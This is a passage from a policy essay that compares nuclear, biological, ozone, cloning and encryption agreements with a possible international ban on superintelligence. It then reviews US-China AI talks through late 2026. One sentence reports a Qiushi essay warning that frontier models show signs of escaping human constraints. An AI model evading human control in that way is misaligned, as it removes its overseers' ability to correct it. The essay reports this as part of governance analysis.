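The 1963 test ban attempted much less. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could check the others from outside their territory, with air samples, seismometers and satellites. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the treaty didn't cover underground tests. The three countries complied, and radioactive fallout declined. But the two superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all underground. France and China didn't sign, and they kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. A cap on large AI training runs could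 have a similar result if developers moved their effort into research that inspectors can't see.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognized nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material or building secret facilities. The agency can't punish anyone, so it reports violations to the UN Security Council.

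Nuclear weapons have spread less than people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Ten have built them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up (Vermeer 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists eight countries that Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought might have nuclear weapons by 1973. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built them, but Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden never did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was not the only reason, because Australia, Germany and Japan also had American protection.

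The treaty has also had serious failures. North Korea left it and built a bomb. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret program in 2002, before inspectors found it. Iran accepted strict limits in 2015, but the United States withdrew from that deal three years later. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference became the third in a row to end without agreement, and its president called the outcome "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives the conflict over Iran as the main cause.

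The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent for stopping countries that are behind in a race than for stopping the leaders. It let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, and the superpowers supported it because they didn't want more rivals. A ban on superintelligence would require the United States and China to give up something they might be the first to have.

### A ban without inspectors

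The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. Members share information voluntarily and are supposed to settle suspicions by consulting one another.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons program in history. An accident at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The program stayed largely hidden until senior scientists began defecting in 1989. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the convention failed to detect the violation because it had no verification and relied too much on countries reporting on themselves.

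The Soviet program also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet it took about 15 years for a senior insider to reach the West. People in a police state don't decide independently whether to talk, because they all fear the same punishment. Many of them may also have thought they were only keeping up with the United States. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of the program who defected in 1992, said he had believed that the United States was cheating too, though it had ended its own program in 1969. When neither side in a trust dilemma can check on the other, one may cheat because it wrongly believes the other is cheating.

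Later negotiators tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected a proposed method partly because it might expose companies' secrets. AI developers could raise the same objection. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 shows that governments can overcome it. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites, and they have overseen the destruction of declared stockpiles. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the convention with the NPT as the strongest precedent for binding limits on AI. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined.

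### The ozone layer

Ozone depletion is the clearest case of an agreement ending a harm caused by the combined actions of many people. Companies used gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Hundreds of millions of people had unintentionally contributed to the hole by buying ordinary products.

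The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their production and use of CFCs, and later amendments phased them out. Governments report their own figures, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they noticed that one CFC was declining more slowly than expected, and they traced much of the excess to eastern China, where emissions then fell. Members restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the protocol, and richer members help poorer ones pay for the change. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals the protocol covers, and the ozone layer should recover over most of the world by around 2040.

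Two other agreements show that treaties can at least partly stop outcomes that no state chose. The Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced the fallout that was putting radioactive strontium in children's teeth, which no government had wanted when it chose to test bombs. The NPT slowed a process in which each country might have acquired nuclear weapons because its neighbors had.

Ozone was an unusually easy case, however. American officials calculated in the 1980s that even if no other country acted, the United States would gain many times the cost of replacing CFCs by preventing skin cancers. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the replacements to the same customers.

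### When scientists held back

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that modified bacteria might escape and cause cancer. In 1974 a committee of leading researchers asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments voluntarily, and laboratories in universities and industry complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume under safety rules.

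The pause lasted about seven months. It could be so short because the scientists already had an idea of what would make the work safe, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. It held because few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another and cared about their reputations. They had little to lose by waiting, since nobody yet sold anything made with the technique. The open letter of 2023 asked for a similar pause from AI companies that already had customers and were competing with one another.

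Asilomar also included a way to end its restrictions, which treaties usually lack. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed major arms and environmental treaties and found that none specifies conditions under which the whole agreement would lapse. He recommends limiting AI for a fixed period while a new organization works out the conditions for resuming development. This resembles Asilomar, but AI researchers have not agreed on an equivalent of a sealed laboratory that would contain a superintelligence.

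Scientists' restraint doesn't bind their governments. While Soviet biologists were joining the consensus at Asilomar, their government was setting up a secret program that used genetic engineering to make deadlier germs.

Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 after 277 attempts, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. There is no binding worldwide treaty. UN members tried to write one but disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 they settled for a declaration without legal force. Dozens of countries enforce their own bans through criminal law and clinic licensing, but no international inspectors look for violations. Restraint has probably held mainly because cloning a person is dangerous for the child and brings little profit or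 power to anyone.

Such restraint can fail. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes, in violation of his country's regulations. Vermeer notes that other researchers knew about his work and didn't stop him. He went to prison for three years, and most scientists continued to refrain from editing embryos. Unlike the rule against editing embryos, a rule against superintelligence might not survive a single violation.

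### The cases side by side

These features help to explain why some limits held and others didn't.

| Case | Military value | Capable actors | Visibility | Substitutes | Shared belief in the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Very high | One, with others close behind | Low inside the Soviet Union | None | Strong, but weaker than mistrust |
| Test ban | High | Four countries | High in the open air | Underground tests | Strong after years of fallout |
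| NPT | Very high | Dozens of countries | Medium, since bombs need rare materials | Protection by an ally | Strong |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Many countries | Very low | Nuclear weapons | Strong in public, weaker in Moscow |
| Ozone | None | A few large producers at first | High, in the air itself | Good, from the same companies | Strong after 1985 |
| Human cloning | None | Some specialist laboratories | Low before a birth | Other fertility treatments | Strong, mostly on moral grounds |
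| Recombinant DNA | Not yet clear | Few laboratories | Low, but within a small community | Other experiments | Shared uncertainty |
| Superintelligence | Possibly decisive | A few companies now, perhaps many later | High for large data centers, low for research | Partial | Disputed |

The most complete successes, on ozone, cloning and recombinant DNA, restricted little that armies wanted at the time. Where military value was high, the agreements that worked were partial. The test ban covered only tests that each side could detect, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the strongest countries keep their nuclear weapons. Superintelligence resembles the atomic bomb of 1946 in its military value, which makes a complete ban much less likely to succeed.

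The number of capable actors is more favorable to an agreement for now, because only a few companies are near the frontier. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and it predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A data center with 100,000 chips is easier to find than a germ laboratory, but a small research team is about as hard to find as a germ laboratory.

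AI systems that extend human abilities are the most obvious substitute for autonomous ones. They would have to earn nearly as much as autonomous systems to do for AI companies what new refrigerants did for DuPont, but competition may push customers toward autonomy.

The biggest disadvantage of negotiating over superintelligence rather than nuclear weapons is that leaders are less convinced of the danger. Finke argues that countries accepted unprecedented IAEA inspections because their leaders were convinced that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. They had seen the destruction of Hiroshima. The danger from superintelligence is still a forecast, and by the time the damage is visible, it may be too late to negotiate.

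### Profit before danger

The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is commercial. Governments paid for the first nuclear weapons and controlled them, and the bomb came about a decade before commercial nuclear power. With AI, the commercial industry came first, and developers already earn billions of dollars although no one has built a superintelligence. If the danger later becomes undeniable, investors, suppliers and millions of customers will already depend on the industry that a government wants to limit.

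CFCs were also profitable before anyone knew they were dangerous, but regulators only had to make companies replace a gas inside a product. A limit on AI would hold back the next version of the product itself, which is what the industry's investors are paying for.

Encryption is a closer match on this point, and its history supports the skeptics. From the late 1970s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, which it classed as a munition. Researchers at first accepted some security review of their work. Then banks and online shops began to need encryption, and American software companies lost sales to foreign ones. According to Vermeer, the consensus had largely disappeared by the 1990s, and most of the controls were gone within a few years of a critical report in 1996. Determined users had been able to get strong encryption despite the controls. Frontier AI is different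 because it needs large numbers of specialized chips, while anyone could copy encryption software at almost no cost.

Horowitz and Kahn doubt that controlling chips can work for AI as controlling uranium does for nuclear weapons. A chain reaction needs rare materials that few countries have, while AI chips have been smuggled into China, and Chinese companies may in time make equally good ones. Like Scott Alexander, they also think AI becomes more useful gradually, without the single threshold that the bomb has. They prefer standards bodies like the one for civil aviation. They concede that superintelligence might have such a threshold, but regard it as an unproven idea. Their argument is therefore much stronger against an "IAEA for AI" covering all uses than against a limit on the few largest projects. Vermeer is more open to the nuclear model for AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build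 and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track.

The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that a treaty can limit a technology even when private companies own it. Companies accepted inspections because the treaty let them keep making nearly all of their products. A limit on superintelligence would have better prospects if it did the same for AI companies, but this becomes harder as their most profitable products get closer to the limit.

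### Whether chosen cases prove anything

History can support either optimism or pessimism about international agreements, depending on which examples one picks. Ozone and cloning suggest that agreements can work, while the Baruch Plan and Soviet anthrax suggest that they can fail. The NPT can support either view, because fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy forecast, but North Korea still built them. The treaty's effect is hard to measure because we can't observe how the Cold War would have gone without it.

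Zaidi and Dafoe partly answer this by treating the Baruch Plan as a single observation. They put less weight on its failure than on how the people involved formed beliefs, kept secrets and changed their minds. Hatz adds that the differences between two technologies can make comparing them useful, by showing which policies won't transfer. These are good reasons to study history, but they aren't evidence of how likely a new agreement is to work.

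Comparing all the major cases is better than picking a few. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe draw on their own comparison of all the major weapon technologies of the past 150 years. They find that a technology is hardest to control when its military and civilian versions look alike and it is used throughout the economy. Inspecting a country's AI might reveal a great deal about its army and industry, whereas inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about its other forces. They conclude that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control.

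This is the most systematic evidence available, and it is discouraging. But it covers only weapons, not ozone or cloning, and it concerns military AI in general more than a limit on the largest training runs. Vaynman and Volpe also show that governments can change how visible a technology is. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept missiles in remote underground silos and launched space rockets from above-ground pads, so outsiders could tell them apart. Governments could likewise require developers to train frontier models only in separate, registered data centers.

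Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinct from civilian AI. They say the cartel could work only if no member could quickly gain a large advantage by cheating. Governments that expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive advantage would therefore be the hardest to bring into any agreement, unless they also expect to lose control of the superintelligence.

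## Whether Washington and Beijing will accept limits

By early December 2026, the United States and China had not agreed to any limit on how capable AI may become. They had agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious accidents, and Trump and Xi had met three times since May. Most public information about the two countries' understandings on AI comes from interviews and short official summaries, and the two governments' accounts don't always match.

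### From Beijing to Washington

The two governments discussed AI before Trump returned to office. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). They signed nothing on AI (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

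In September, after Amodei's first essay on pacing, the heads of several American companies called for a slower race. Beijing dismissed such calls as "fearmongering". Before receiving Xi at the White House on September 24, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

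Neither government wanted to slow down, and *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi both rebuffed the companies' calls. But Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse.

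Both governments announced two results from the summit, a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published them late on September 25 in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) listed the same two the next day. Both documents set the next round of the dialogue for November.

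The versions use different names for the technology. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two sides had agreed on the term, while Xinhua, China's state news agency, kept using "artificial intelligence". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked about the new name, said only that it respected Trump's choice and "attaches importance" to it. Since the American term means AI in general, neither version commits anyone to discuss machines that surpass people at nearly all intellectual work.

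The announcements also don't explain how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. The reporting requirement might cover a stolen model, a cyberattack by a runaway agent and an alarming laboratory test result, or only the cyberattack.

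The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, held in the United States shortly before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement helps because trade officials already meet regularly, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who pressed for the incident channel, can speak to Trump directly. But it also ties talks about AI accidents to arguments over tariffs and soybeans. The trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and if it collapsed, the AI talks might stop too.

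### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. Comparing test methods would help prepare for a limit, because the two governments can't agree on a threshold for dangerous capabilities until they measure those capabilities in similar ways.

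A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that there was still no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Washington announced its new chip rule on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met again at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

There are three accounts of what the two leaders agreed about AI in Shenzhen. Trump gave his in an interview with NBC, saying that both leaders thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but that they hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

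The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It doesn't mention guardrails or record a reply from Trump. Xinhua also reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, which could include AI.

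The third account comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention this either.

Bessent also described the military agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker, because a general could approve an attack in the morning and let AI choose every target for the rest of the day. The Pentagon might not accept the stronger version, since in February it moved to punish Anthropic for refusing to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons.

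Eight days after Bessent's interview, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Like any rule about human approval, it would be very hard to verify. It also limits how armed forces use AI but not how capable the AI may be, so both countries could follow it perfectly and still race to superintelligence.

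Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His stated reason was that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

His seemingly contradictory statements since May are consistent if he distinguishes between talking about AI and restricting it. He has accepted a hotline, regular talks and undefined "minimum guardrails", but has rejected anything that would slow American companies. On this interpretation, the guardrails would have to place very little burden on those companies.

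It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. As of November 17, the talks were still described as "due". Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, but Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What Beijing says it wants

Xi's position has been steadier than Trump's. In both September and November he asked for cooperation on safety and said that AI must stay under human control. He hasn't publicly asked for a slower pace, a cap on training or a ban on superintelligence.

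If Yudkowsky, Soares and Miotti are right that nobody could control a superintelligence, a government that took the principle of "under human control" seriously would have to forbid one. But a developer that believed its system was under control could accept the same principle and keep building. The principle would limit development only if the two countries agreed on how to test for control and what to do with a system that failed.

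Chinese suspicion of American motives is one reason Beijing hasn't gone further. Experts quoted in the state-run Global Times saw both the American call for a slowdown and the determination to win as ways of containing China. Their suspicion has some basis, since the American companies asking for a slower race are ahead in it and Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip controls while it negotiates.

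Other Chinese writing takes the danger much more seriously. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

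Qiushi publishes what the party leadership is willing to have its officials read, so the essay shows that officials are now allowed to discuss extinction from AI as a serious possibility. It doesn't commit the government to anything, but it is hard to reconcile with the official line two months earlier that American warnings were fearmongering. The government may be changing its mind, or it may object mainly to hearing the warning from an American company that supports chip controls.

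The American response should depend on what Chinese leaders believe. If they doubt the danger, they would need better evidence or outside pressure to accept limits. If they believe in the danger but distrust the United States, they would need fair terms and verification.

PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the U.S. and Chinese governments each see the other as the obstacle. That fits a trust dilemma, in which each would accept limits if it trusted the other to do the same, but two governments that intended to race anyway would also blame each other. An offer to accept a limit on AI development if the other country did would help distinguish these cases, but neither leader seems to have made one publicly.

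### Who decides in Washington

Trump has the most power over whether the United States negotiates a limit, and he is the American leader most clearly opposed to one. But he can change course quickly, as he has on chip exports. A serious accident, or a deal he could present as a victory, might do more to change his mind than further arguments about risk.

The Treasury is more interested in managing the danger, though it also wants to win. In his November speech, Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. Ten days later he told CNBC that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He argued that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, which is probably why he was able to get it. It required neither side to give up a competitive advantage, so it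 is weak evidence that either would accept a measure that did.

Bessent also gave some reason to doubt that the chips now on offer could persuade China to show restraint. China may purchase Nvidia's H200 with a license, but he reported a "paucity of orders" because Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips. In September, Stan had also found that the licensed chips weren't selling. If Beijing is discouraging purchases of the H200, a promise to sell more of them would give Washington little leverage. Access to Nvidia's best chips might give it much more, but would also help China catch up if the deal failed.

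Congress will be more open to limits from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Mike Johnson, who rejected both a moratorium and an international agency, will no longer be Speaker. The new majority could pass something like the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government slow the growth of capabilities at home. But Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Congress also can't negotiate with China, though it can hold hearings, fund research on verification and pass laws that a later president could ask China to match. A treaty would need a president willing to sign it and the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

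The leading companies have asked for a slower race but have agreed to much milder terms with the government. In September they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, a voluntary pact under which they are due to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. It has no force of law, so a company that left would risk its reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill. The companies also used the occasion to back building more data centers.

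The accord could matter for an agreement with China if the auditors learned to check what frontier developers do internally. China would want evidence that American companies were obeying a limit, and hardly anyone outside those companies could now provide it. But auditors whom the companies choose and pay wouldn't reassure Beijing much.

### What the public wants

Americans are more willing to slow AI down than their government is. A Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 adults in September and October 2025 found 64 percent support for a conditional ban. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its poll is worth comparing with others.

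Gallup asked a broader question in April and May 2025. Of the 3,128 American adults it surveyed, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Gallup asked about AI in general and combined safety with data security, so some of the 80 percent may have been thinking mainly of data security. Neither result shows how many people would still accept a slower pace if they expected China to keep going, which is the choice American politicians say they face.

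Comparable surveys on superintelligence in China are much harder to find. People there are more positive about AI in general than Americans are. When the polling company Ipsos asked in 2024 whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, 83 percent in China agreed, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than the population as a whole. The answers suggest that China's leaders face less public pressure to restrict AI than American politicians do. They don't show that the Chinese public would oppose a ban on superintelligence, because someone who likes AI products may also want a ban.

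Public support may matter more for keeping an agreement than for starting one. Voters rarely choose a president because of arms control, but most would probably support a limit on superintelligence if a president wanted to sign one, at least until opponents argued that China was cheating.

### First steps or a substitute

Earlier, Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed four things that a common limit requires. The talks between Trump and Xi have so far produced little of any of them.

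| Requirement | What the two governments had by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A shared definition of the problem | A shared wish to keep AI under human control, but no public definition of a serious incident or of "minimum guardrails" |
| Agreement on where to set the limit | None |
| Means of checking compliance | A channel through which each side can report its own incidents |
| Credible punishment for violations | None |

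On a hopeful reading, agreements between rivals usually begin this way. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages could travel between them, and signed the test ban that August. The draft treaty also anticipates that binding limits will come last. In Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group made a similar point about trade. He thought the two sides might start with something relatively easy, such as farm goods, because early results can build trust for harder subjects, including AI and chip controls.

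When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, they had been negotiating over nuclear tests for about five years, and each knew roughly what it wanted. The hotline supplemented those talks. The United States and China also have a hotline, but no one has announced that they are negotiating a limit, so the comparison with 1963 is less encouraging than it looks.

On the pessimistic reading, the talks let both governments appear responsible while they keep racing. A leader asked about superintelligence can point to a dialogue, a channel and a promise about military decisions, none of which slows AI training. The channel might even make leaders more comfortable with the race, because they could expect a warning before an accident got out of hand. They might not get one, since governments have reasons to hide their failures.

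The record so far fits the pessimistic reading somewhat better. In the six months between the Beijing and Shenzhen summits, the leaders went from "standard guardrails" to "minimum guardrails" without publicly defining either, and Washington tightened its chip controls just before the last meeting. But six months is a short time in arms control. A dialogue about how to test models could become a negotiation about limits fairly quickly if either government wanted it to, since the officials would already know one another and share some terms.

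A few developments would show which reading is right. The most useful would be an agreed list of incidents each side must report, because writing one would force both governments to say what they consider dangerous. It would also help if technical experts joined the trade officials, and if the dialogue survived the next quarrel over tariffs. The strongest sign would be either government asking what the other would want in return for slowing down.
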